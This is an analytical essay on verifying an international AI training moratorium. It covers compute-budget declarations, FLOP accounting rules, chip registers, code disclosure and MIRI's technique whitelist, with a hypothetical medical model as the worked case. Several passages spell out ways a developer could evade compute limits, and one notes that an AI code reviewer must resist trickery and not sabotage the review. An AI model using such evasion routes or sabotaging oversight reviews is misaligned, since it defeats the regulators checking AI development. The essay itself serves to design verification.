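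South Korea's government said that it had known nothing and that only the institute's president had authorised the laser experiments. If so, the institute had misled the government that vouched for it. The government then filed the missing reports, opened its sites and let the IAEA seal the equipment. The IAEA's board concluded that the failure was "of serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant and there was no sign the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It imposed no penalty. The board also credited the Additional Protocol, which was partly justified, although the samples had already exposed the plutonium experiment before the Protocol took effect. Inspectors couldn't confirm how much uranium metal the laboratories had made because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994.

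### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta district near Damascus, and declared a stockpile. According to an OPCW (2026) progress report from March, the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have all been destroyed.

Syria's list was badly incomplete. *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (Global Issues, 2025) recounts that inspectors began raising problems with it in 2014, and that the government of Bashar al-Assad amended it 20 times without satisfying them. By March 2026 the OPCW had reported 26 outstanding issues and resolved 7 of them. An amendment isn't a bad sign in itself, because a developer should correct its own mistakes. But 20 amendments that still didn't match the evidence suggest that Assad's government was conceding as little as it could.

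In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, which meant that the government had either kept an undeclared stock or made more. According to Al-Bab (2025), Syria then got 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the 19 open issues. When it didn't, the other parties suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding office in the organisation, but this didn't produce a complete declaration either.

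The fall of Assad's government in December 2024 helped inspectors, because the new government gave them access and documents. *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, January 2026) reports that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). UN News' *Syria* adds that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Even this physical find didn't settle the argument, because Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and called the organisation compromised.

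Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs by August. The newspaper's Arabic edition reports that in early November they identified more equipment that probably belonged to the programme. Inspectors first doubted the declaration twelve years ago, and nobody can yet say it is complete.

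### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some of this carries over to AI hardware, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as detectable and measurable. An inspector can count 2,048 H100s and count them again a month later. A moratorium, however, limits what the chips compute, and computation leaves no physical residue. After 43 days of training, the chips look the same whether they processed radiology reports or computer code. In Seoul, two particles revealed an experiment 15 years after it took place, and laboratory analysis later showed that it could not have happened after 1982. An AI training run leaves only the model and any records made at the time, and the developer can delete both.

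The nuclear balance sheet also can't detect the theft of model weights. A stolen kilogram of plutonium leaves the next physical inventory a kilogram short, but copying the medical model's 100 gigabytes leaves the original in place, so the books still balance and copies have to be accounted for in some other way.

Quantity limits also protect less for AI training than for chemicals or nuclear material. A laboratory that lies about why it needs Schedule 1 chemicals can still hold only a small amount, which limits the damage, and even the one tonne that a whole state may hold is tiny beside the thousands of tonnes in Cold War stockpiles. An exemption for training runs of 3e24 FLOP doesn't limit the damage in this way, since that much compute was enough to train DeepSeek-V3. And while the IAEA's board could reasonably regard 200 milligrams of enriched uranium as insignificant, anyone with one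 undeclared copy of a model's weights has the whole model.

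## Declaring the compute budget and the facility

Because chips keep no trace of how much they have computed, the medical developer has to declare a compute budget before training starts and describe the machines it will use.

### Two calculations of the same run

The developer can calculate its budget from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU applies its AI Act to large models, give a formula for each. For dense models, the model-based formula uses a rule of thumb, six operations per weight per training token, which gives 3e24 FLOP for the medical run.

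The hardware formula multiplies what the chips could do by how hard and how long they work:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

For the medical cluster, the calculation is 2,048 × 9.89e14 × 0.40 × 3.7 million seconds (about 43 days), which again gives 3e24. The run uses 2.1 million chip-hours.

A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the model formula should count only those active weights. If the medical model had 50 billion weights but used 10 billion at a time, the run would take 6e23 FLOP and wouldn't need an exemption. The formula ignores some computation that grows with the length of the training texts, but this is usually small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8e25 FLOP, against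 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation.

The weak point of the hardware formula is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for language models. In 43 days, the medical cluster would perform 1.5e24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 4.5e24 at 60%. A developer that declared 40% and achieved 55% would gain 1.1e24 FLOP without using more chips or training for longer. That gain alone is more than the moratorium allows without an exemption.

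A declaration should include both the model figure and the hardware figure because they rest on different facts. Understating the number of tokens lowers the model figure but doesn't change how many chips are in the building or how long they run. The hardware figure is also easier for outsiders to confirm and reveals less about the design. Unlike a total for the whole cluster, the model figure can show how much compute went into each stage of training. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both.

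The two totals can also match when both are wrong. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by counting the tokens the cluster processes each second, converting them to FLOP with the model formula, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. If the developer leaves out a fifth of its tokens, its utilisation figure will be a fifth too low, and the totals will still match. The declaration therefore has to explain how the developer got its utilisation figure, and inspectors will want evidence that doesn't depend on the token count, such as power draw.

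Even honestly reported figures will differ somewhat. Erben and colleagues found that, for 23 models with enough published information, the figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One ordinary cause is that developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them would add two operations per weight per token, a third more than the model formula predicts.

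Erben and colleagues combine the estimates into a single number using the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. For estimates of 3e24 and 4.2e24, these are about 3.55e24 and 3.5e24, so the inconsistency hardly matters. Under a moratorium, averaging is the bigger problem, because a developer could halve the geometric mean by understating one estimate by a factor of four. It would be better to keep both estimates, require the developer to explain the gap, and compare the higher one with the limit. The study's example of an implausible gap is one of more than tenfold. That threshold may be adequate for sorting models by order of magnitude, but it would let a run of 3e25 FLOP pass as the medical run.

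### What goes into the total

The figure of 3e24 describes one clean pass through the data. A real project also uses compute for trial runs, crashed runs, abandoned attempts and generating data with other models. The European methods are meant to predict how capable the finished model will be, so they mostly leave out work that didn't shape it. Under a moratorium, "failed" runs also matter because they can leave behind a usable model.

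Crashes matter least. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures every three hours lowered utilisation by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. Rollbacks can waste more. If the medical run becomes unstable and the developer returns on day 20 to a checkpoint from day 12, it discards eight days of work, or 5.6e23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not count this compute. The European Commission probably wouldn't either, since it excludes compute that helps a model only through lessons people learn. Scher and colleagues have no express rule for failed runs, but they define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and the discarded eight days fit that definition. Counting them seems right for an exempted run, because there is only the developer's word that the run was unstable, and the developer still has the day-20 checkpoint unless it deletes it.

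Before the main run, developers train small models to choose settings and measure utilisation. Both European methods leave out these trials. In MIRI's draft, reporting starts at 1e22 FLOP, which the medical cluster reaches in about three and a half hours, so the developer could run seven unreported trials a day. The draft's definition of a training run does include "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer tries many settings systematically. Officials could use this to treat a hundred small trials as one large run, but they would have to decide what "large-scale" means. They would not have to decide this if the developer declared a total for all trials.

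The model formula is unreliable for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts and the developer may train on only a few of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, or 1e11 FLOP for the medical model, and training on it takes three times as much. If the model generates a trillion tokens and the developer trains on the best tenth, generation takes 1e23 FLOP and training takes 3e22. The model formula, applied to the training tokens, gives only the 3e22. The European Commission counts all generated samples, so a developer that generates 100 and keeps 10 has to count all 100.

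Erben and colleagues also count the compute used to generate the attempts, because the attempts depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4e13 FLOP to generate each move and 1e11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the compute. The definition by Scher and colleagues covers reinforcement learning and self-play but doesn't mention the generated text. Their limit for post-training is 1e23 FLOP. The medical developer's reinforcement learning would exceed that limit at 1.3e23 FLOP if generating the text is counted, but would stay under it at 3e22 FLOP if not.

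The methods disagree most about synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Suppose the developer uses an existing dense model with 400 billion weights to write a trillion tokens of artificial clinical notes, which takes about 8e23 FLOP. The European Commission counts that compute unless the text is publicly accessible, on the grounds that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. The developer could therefore take 8e23 FLOP off its total by posting the notes online before training. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, to avoid putting companies that make their own data at a disadvantage to those that buy it. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act names synthetic data generation as something to count. Scher and colleagues have no rule for synthetic data.

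In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would make even a tiny student of a 1e26 FLOP teacher illegal, which would be absurd. If the teacher doesn't change during distillation, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run it but not to train it, though they regard the wider question of how to account for distillation as unsettled. But a student can gain abilities that would have taken far more than 3e24 FLOP to train from scratch, and a student of a general-purpose model may learn much that is unrelated to medicine, so the declaration should at least name the teacher.

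A developer might also split one large run into several legal ones. For runs done in sequence, the European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after starting the main pre-training run as part of the same model. MIRI's draft has no rule for adding up post-training runs, so ten runs of 9e22 FLOP would each be within its limit, though inspectors could still refuse to approve them.

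Dividing the work in parallel is harder to handle. Suppose the developer trains three models from scratch at 9e23 FLOP each and averages their weights. The European Commission would count the total, 2.7e24 FLOP, as would Erben and colleagues. If the developer instead combines the three in a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, 9e23 FLOP, which is under the ceiling. They admit that companies could use this to hide FLOP but see no sign that it would become common. A moratorium would give companies a much stronger reason to try it, so its rule should add up the compute used to train all the parts.

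The number format affects both the FLOP count and the speed of a run. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and each halving of the length roughly doubles their speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, so the medical run takes 3e24 FLOP in any format. MIRI's rule takes the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so the run would still count as 3e24 in 8-bit but as about 6e24 in 32-bit. The developer has to declare the format because the hardware formula depends on chip speed. If it declared 16-bit but trained in 8-bit, its 2,048 chips could do 6e24 FLOP in 43 days at 40% utilisation, twice the run's 3e24. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working in 8-bit at 50% utilisation would reach the 1e24 ceiling in two years, compared with about five in 16-bit at 40%.

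Some experimental models store each weight in about one bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the model formula might fall to 0.16 for such models. That would reduce the medical run to 8e22 FLOP, far below the ceiling, with the same number of weights and tokens. But they derived the 0.16 from energy use, not from a count of operations. It is also hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally, which a moratorium should follow by counting the additions.

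The table applies the three methods to a project that includes several of these activities, plus trial runs totaling 1e23 FLOP. Figures are in units of 1e24 FLOP.

| Work | FLOP used | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Eight discarded days | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Trial runs | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Unclear |
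| Attempts written in reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Training on the best attempts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Private synthetic notes from another model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No rule |
| Total | 4.59 | 3.93 | 3.13 | At least 3.69 |

A developer could honestly declare 3.1e24 or 3.9e24 FLOP for the same project, depending on which work it counts, so an exemption that gives the limit only as "3e24 FLOP" could lead to a dispute. The safest approach is for the developer to list every kind of work and for the exemption to specify which items count towards the budget. Safety testing should be on the list but outside the budget, since developers could otherwise save FLOP by testing less. The European Commission already excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

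Erben and colleagues would let companies skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute. They reason that the EU's thresholds concern orders of magnitude, so small errors don't matter. In the medical run, 20% is 6e23 FLOP, sixty times the level at which MIRI's draft starts requiring reports.

### How far a run may exceed its budget

An estimate made before training will be a little wrong. The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the company believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For the medical run, that means anything from 2.1e24 to 3.9e24 FLOP. This margin is reasonable when the only question is whether a company must file a notice, but it would be much too generous as a limit on a permitted run, because the extra 9e23 FLOP is nearly enough for another whole run at the ceiling.

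Being unsure how much compute a run will need is also different from deciding to train for longer. The developer chooses the number of tokens and its software counts them, so it has little excuse for exceeding 10 trillion. Chip-hours are harder to predict, because hardware breaks and utilisation may be lower than expected. An exemption might therefore allow 5% extra on the model figure and 15% on chip-hours. These percentages are illustrative, since neither MIRI's draft nor the Commission's guidelines set a limit for overruns. A 5% margin would give the medical developer about two more days of training, while 30% would give it almost 13.

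The developer would have to get a new approval before it used up the margin. It should be able to predict an overrun, because it can compare its progress with the plan every day. The European Commission expects similar monitoring from companies whose estimates fall below its threshold. If approval is slow, the developer can save a checkpoint and pause training without ruining the model, although idle chips are expensive.

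A tight margin gives developers a reason to declare more compute than they need, for instance 4e24 FLOP for a run that needs 3e24. Officials can compare the declared figure with the planned number of weights and tokens, which should reveal most overstatements. The permission should also lapse when the declared run ends, so that the developer can't use the leftover 1e24 FLOP on a different model.

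### The chip register and the facility

Under Article V of MIRI's draft, states would have to keep every set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. The medical cluster is 128 times that size, so the international body would know about it before anyone proposed a run on it. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work together. A set also exceeds the limit if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues added this condition to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small sets.

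Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. Broken chips would stay on the register until the international body certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report working chips as faulty and use them elsewhere.

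The 90-day cycle for updating the register is too slow for an exempted run. If the state updated its register on 28 February, the next update would be due on 29 May. The medical run could start on 1 March and finish in mid-April without appearing in either update. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, which should reveal any legal delivery of extra chips between updates, but an inspector would still be working from an old list. The developer should declare the exact hardware on the first day of the run and report changes as they happen.

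This declaration has to name the operator as well as the address. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may decide what runs on them, so inspectors need to know whom to ask for access and whom to ask for records. Article V suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Serial numbers help inspectors account for chips that have failed or been replaced. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100s, and a failure every three hours on that cluster would correspond to about one a day on a cluster of 2,048. Some of those failures would require replacing a chip. If the declaration gives only a total, an inspector who finds 30 chips in a storeroom can't tell whether they are spares, broken chips or part of a second cluster.

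The connections between chips matter because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. A thousand chips on slow links can serve a thousand separate users but would struggle to train one large model. A new network switch could therefore change whether a facility can train a large model, even if its chip count stays the same. Erben and colleagues note that access to a very large number of chips on a fast network for a certain length of time is itself evidence of a large training run.

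The medical developer owns its chips, but many developers rent theirs. When a developer rents, the cloud company should file its own statement of which chips it supplied and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and for monitoring performance. The statement gives an upper limit on what a customer could have trained on that company's chips, though a customer can spread its work over several providers. The statement is also less useful as a check when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group.

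The declaration also needs to cover the facility's other tenants. If the building holds 4,096 chips and the developer says it uses half and a bank rents the rest, adding the bank's 2,048 chips could double the size of the run. The international body needs to know which machines the bank rents, and the bank should confirm this, but nobody has to publish the bank's name or see its data.

A run across several sites needs a single declaration. If the developer divided its chips equally among four cities, each site would do 7.5e23 FLOP, which looks like a legal run below the ceiling. Each facility's entry should carry the same run number, and the developer should add up the sites. The hardware formula still works if some chips are faster or join late. The European Commission has companies use an average speed weighted by the number of each type of chip, and calculate periods with different numbers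 of chips separately. If the four cities are in four countries, one government should take responsibility for the total, because each of the others can confirm only the quarter done in its own country.

### What EU and US law have required

No law has required a full declaration of this kind, but the EU and the United States have both required companies to report large training runs. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if its general-purpose model exceeds 1e25 FLOP. It must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the company learns that it will. Companies allocate chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The medical developer would not have to notify the Commission, because its run uses only 3e24 FLOP.

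In the notice, the European Commission asks for the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3e25, and an explanation of how the company arrived at it. It doesn't ask where the chips are. The Act's separate rules on technical documentation cover more. The company doesn't need permission to start training. According to the guidelines, enforcement with fines starts on 2 August 2026.

A company can argue in its notice to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. This resembles an application for an exemption. The company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument and later finds that the information was incorrect, misleading or substantially incomplete, it can reverse the decision. An exemption from a moratorium could sensibly be revocable on the same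 grounds.

Erben and colleagues would ask for much more in the notice, including the number and type of chips, expected utilisation, number formats, likely hardware failures, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. The declaration for an exempted run would need to cover close to the same list. Companies would file the notice once they have committed the chips, which in Erben and colleagues' timeline happens between a few days and two weeks before training. That is too late for an agency that has to approve the run, but the utilisation figure depends on trials held only two to six weeks before training. The medical developer could file a provisional declaration earlier and correct it after the trials.

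The United States had a reporting duty from October 2023 until January 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 1e26 operations. They had to describe their training activities, their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The medical run would have been exempt from reporting if it was trained on radiology reports and clinical notes, but thirty times over the threshold if it was trained mainly on genomes. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, a useful precedent for models that replace multiplications with additions.

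The order also required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 1e20 operations a second, as Erben and colleagues describe. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and the medical cluster has roughly 2% of that capacity. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Trump revoked the order before the department made the rule final. Asking about the next six months was a good idea, because a 43-day run can begin and end between two quarterly reports that cover only the past.

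## Declaring the architecture and training methods

Inspectors know from the compute budget and the chip register how much arithmetic the medical developer will do. The model's capabilities also depend on its design and how the developer trains it.

### From two words to the full code

A model's architecture specifies which calculations it performs on an input, in what order, and how many weights each one uses. Most language models are transformers, which process each token by calculating how relevant the other tokens in the text are to it. The training algorithm is the procedure for changing the weights. It includes the optimiser, which sets how far and in which direction each weight moves after each batch of text. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. The training code is the software that implements all of this and divides the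 work among 2,048 chips.

A developer could disclose a model's architecture and training methods at three levels of detail. The least detailed is a category, such as "dense transformer". This is enough to show which weights the compute formula should count, but thousands of quite different models fit it.

A technical description might take ten pages. The medical developer could declare 62 layers, a width of 8,192 (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), a widely used optimiser called Adam, and the planned learning rates. An inspector can check some of this against the compute budget, because a standard dense transformer follows another rule of thumb:

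weights ≈ 12 × number of layers × width²

With 62 layers, the medical model has 12 × 62 × 8,192², or about 50 billion, parameters, as declared. With 80 layers, it would have about 64 billion, and training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 3.9e24 FLOP, well over the budget.

The deepest level of disclosure is the full code, which includes details that the developer forgot to describe or preferred not to mention. Under MIRI's draft, developers would submit all of it.

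### Why a compute figure doesn't limit capability

A FLOP ceiling limits capability only if a given number of FLOP produces roughly the same capability whoever uses it, and the evidence is against that. Besides the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. By that estimate, a developer using older architectures would need about 2.2e25 FLOP to match what the medical run achieves with 3e24. If someone found another improvement that large during the moratorium, a developer could use it without changing its declared compute.

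Officials can't fix this by multiplying every declaration by a standard efficiency factor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at small and large scale. A factor measured on small models may therefore be wrong for a model with 50 billion weights, so somebody has to know which methods the developer is using and at what size.

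The declared methods can also reveal forbidden research. MIRI's draft restricts research into better training methods, but much of that research is easy to hide. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, who found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than 8 H100s, which is half the size at which a cluster has to be declared. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a big cluster, such as the medical developer's 2,048 chips. Inspectors monitor the big clusters, and if they read the training code there, they might recognise an unpublished method.

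This second argument holds only if reviewers see the full code, because a technical description contains only what the developer chose to include. Scher acknowledges that reviewing code on monitored chips does nothing about a method that a developer invents and uses entirely in a secret data centre. The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that whoever reads the code can recognise what matters.

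### Trade secrets and the regulator as a source of leaks

Developers will object that their methods are trade secrets. A company may have spent years and a lot of computing time learning which settings work, and a competitor who saw the code could skip that work.

MIRI's draft reduces this risk by letting inspectors read the code on site and forbidding them to take data or storage devices away. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes two comparable arrangements in European law. Under confidential disclosure, only specific authorities see sensitive information, and they have a legal duty to keep it secret. In competition cases, courts can also use "confidentiality rings" to restrict access to documents.

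These rules protect files better than ideas. An inspector can't memorise 100 gigabytes of weights or a hospital's clinical notes, but can remember which optimiser a company uses and how it is set. Scher likewise notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

Leaks of this kind would hurt the moratorium as well as the developer. With a new method as valuable as the transformer, the owner of an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could match a 1e24 FLOP model in about eight months instead of five years. An inspectorate that reads every developer's code learns their best methods, so it has to be very good at keeping them secret.

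Article X of MIRI's draft protects this information poorly, because it has the technical body give the United States and China everything it "receives or generates", without filtering. If staff read code only on site, the body may never hold a copy to pass on, but their notes would still go to both governments. This seems to conflict with the draft's ban on sharing prohibited research. It is also largely unnecessary, because both countries' inspectors can read the code at the facility. The body could send the two governments its verdict without describing the method. Criminal penalties for inspectors who leak would also help, and Scher and colleagues point out that IAEA staff already face them.

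Some of the code could stay unread unless a dispute arose. The medical developer could file a cryptographic hash of its code before training and keep the code itself in a safe. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file or construct a second file with the same hash. If inspectors became suspicious on day 30, the developer would have to produce code that gives the filed hash, so it couldn't substitute a more innocent version. The developer should add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise a competitor who obtained the hash of a short settings file could try every plausible combination of settings until one matched.

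Scher suggests something similar, a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code that can be audited later. But a hash doesn't show whether the code uses a forbidden method, so it can't help anyone decide whether to approve a run. It also doesn't show that the chips ran the hashed code, which has to be checked in other ways.

A reasonable compromise is to disclose in stages. The medical developer would give the category and the model's size when it applied, and would add the technical description before the decision. A few inspectors would then read the full code on site before training began, and the developer would file a new hash whenever the code changed. The international body's headquarters would never hold the code. The inspectors would still have read it, which is a real drawback for the company, but a fair condition for permission to train at three times the legal limit.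 For a small run near 1e22 FLOP, a description and a hash might be enough.

### Reviewers who can't tell what matters

The code for a large training run can fill many thousands of lines, most of which move data or handle faults, and an important improvement might take up only one line. Even the developer often can't tell whether an idea will work at scale without trying it, and an inspector with a week to read the code would find it much harder to tell.

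Scher proposes that an AI screen much of the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings that bear on compliance, such as a program containing a new training algorithm. Inspectors would never see the rest, which would also help protect trade secrets. The difficulties Scher lists are serious, though. Inspectors would need to know that the right review took place every time. The AI would have to be good at the job, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the review. Companies already use AI code reviewers, but mainly to find bugs and security holes.

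Of 28 ways to verify research restrictions, Scher considers reviewing training for novel methods especially valuable, and counts automated code review among the best ways to monitor organisations that have declared themselves. The ranking is based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits, and no trial supports it. Scher also deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should forbid. Inspectors are to look for novel methods "of relevance", but someone else must decide what is relevant, and reviewers are likely to get that wrong.

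The developer could make the inspector's job easier by naming a published training recipe and listing every way its own code departs from it. An inspector could read a list of 15 departures carefully. If the developer left out a sixteenth, its declaration would be incomplete, and it couldn't argue that the inspector should have spotted the change.

### The technique whitelist

MIRI's draft instead uses an AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods kept by the technical body. Any run above 1e22 FLOP may use only methods on the list. An inspector then only has to check whether a method is listed, rather than judge how much it matters, and the developer can check the list before applying.

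The draft defines methods very broadly, to include architectures, optimisers, ways of splitting text into tokens, ways of dividing work among chips, and the selection and generation of training data. Prompting doesn't count, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A list of permitted methods would therefore be long, and it would be hard to decide how specific each entry should be. An entry that names only the optimiser Adam would presumably permit any learning rate, but if it also specified the learning rate, many developers would need an amendment. Familiar methods can also be much more effective in combination, and a list of single techniques would permit every combination of them.

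The technical body may change the whitelist, but the United States or China can veto its decisions. The draft sets no deadline for considering a new entry. It lets the body's director-general make urgent 30-day changes to the compute thresholds, the size of declared clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but that provision doesn't mention the whitelist. If researchers discovered that a listed method was far more powerful than expected, the director-general could respond urgently only by restricting research on it or lowering the thresholds, and it isn't clear that either step would remove the method from the whitelist.

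Any such list goes out of date, but this is less of a problem under a moratorium that also restricts research, because a list stays accurate for longer when few new methods appear. An outdated list most hurts developers with new methods that the moratorium is supposed to encourage.

Suppose a university team develops a method for training medical models to flag uncertain diagnoses. The method is new, so it isn't on the whitelist. The team can test it without approval below 1e22 FLOP, enough to train a model with a billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, as long as the work isn't restricted research. The developer could use the method in the medical run only if the technical body added it to the whitelist and neither government objected. An exemption would lift the compute ceiling for the run, but the draft includes no exception to the whitelist.

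Officials would have good reason to hesitate, because safety methods often improve capability as well. Training on human preferences, for example, makes models better behaved and much more useful. The paper by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "significantly" increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems or "dramatically" cut the compute they need, but permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is stricter and covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency. Under that wording, research on a safety method that also made the model slightly more accurate would be restricted.

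Listing a method also makes it public, because developers have to see the list to follow it. A company that wanted approval for its own optimiser would have to share it with competitors, and the listing would reveal an efficient method to anyone with 16 H100s. A provisional approval for one named run, with an expiry date, would avoid most of this disclosure. It would also let the team with the diagnosis method test it at scale before anyone decided whether to list it for everyone.

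### What the EU asks for

The EU already requires developers to document their methods, though in much less depth. Annex XI of its AI Act sets out the technical documentation that companies must keep for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. As a guide, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it meets a training threshold of 1e23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The medical model, at 3e24 FLOP, would pass that test if it writes text, though its developer could argue that it is too specialised to count.

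Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form recommends a length for most answers about methods and marks who may see each one, such as the AI Office or downstream companies. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and downstream companies build the model into their own products.

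| Item | Recommended length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| Main design features and the reasons for them | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of weights, to two significant figures | A number | AI Office |
| Number of weights, as a range | A tick in a box | National authorities, downstream companies |
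| Training process | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How and why the developer made key choices | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

A twenty-word description of the architecture gives little more than its category. The training process gets a short technical description, and the sample answer names the Adam optimiser and two stages of training but gives no learning rate. An inspector could not use these answers to reproduce the run or find a new method in it. The form has enough detail for its purpose, which is to help officials and customers understand a product, but the declaration for an exempted run would need far more.

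Access is also much narrower than under MIRI's draft. The authorities see the documentation only if the AI Office requests it, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The Act's confidentiality rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. The EU can limit access this much because no rival government insists on doing its own checks.

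When the European Commission formally evaluates a model, the Act lets it request access to the model by technical means "including source code", according to a 2026 Commission regulation. The regulation, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets the procedure and covers the protection of confidential information. The EU therefore also requires disclosure in stages, with a summary on request and the code only if an evaluation calls for it.

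Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a company must have its documentation ready when it puts the model on the market, which is too late for a moratorium because an exempted run would already be over. Developers of many open-source models don't have to prepare it for the authorities if they publish the architecture and the weights, which also happens after training. The rule that companies must update the documentation when something relevant changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model's release is well worth copying, because it lets an investigator see what a company claimed at the time.

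### A new optimiser in week three

Suppose the medical developer declares that it will use the Adam optimiser. On day 15, its engineers want to switch to another one that did better in their small experiments.

By then the run has used about 1e24 FLOP and has 2e24 left. If the new optimiser is twice as efficient as Adam (an invented figure), the rest of the run will achieve what would have taken 4e24 FLOP with Adam, and the developer will end up with roughly the model that Adam would have produced with 5e24 FLOP in total. The compute declaration would remain correct, because the run would still use 2,048 chips for 43 days and process 10 trillion tokens, and the optimiser's own arithmetic is a tiny share of the training compute.

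A developer that switches from Adam to another optimizer may have to report the change, depending on what it declared. If it declared only a "dense transformer", the declaration would still be true. A technical description that named Adam would be false unless amended, and the new code would no longer match the filed hash. The developer would describe the switch in the European form's 400 words, but only after the model was finished.

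MIRI's draft counts optimisers as methods, so a developer who wants to switch from Adam to another optimiser during a run must choose one on the whitelist. If the switch was also approved in advance as a small modification, the developer can make it and report it. It would be unwise to give that approval freely, since changing the optimiser can matter far more than slightly lowering the learning rate. Without advance approval, the developer should continue with Adam while the inspectors decide. Waiting does little harm unless Adam has made the run unstable and the chips have to stand idle.

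The inspectors should ask for the small experiments and for the checkpoint from just before the switch. If they believe the twofold gain, they could approve the new optimiser and cut the remaining budget from 2e24 to 1e24 FLOP. But the gain may be smaller or larger at 50 billion weights, and nobody will know until the run is well under way. It would be safer to approve the switch for a few days of training, compare the results with Adam's, and then set the budget.

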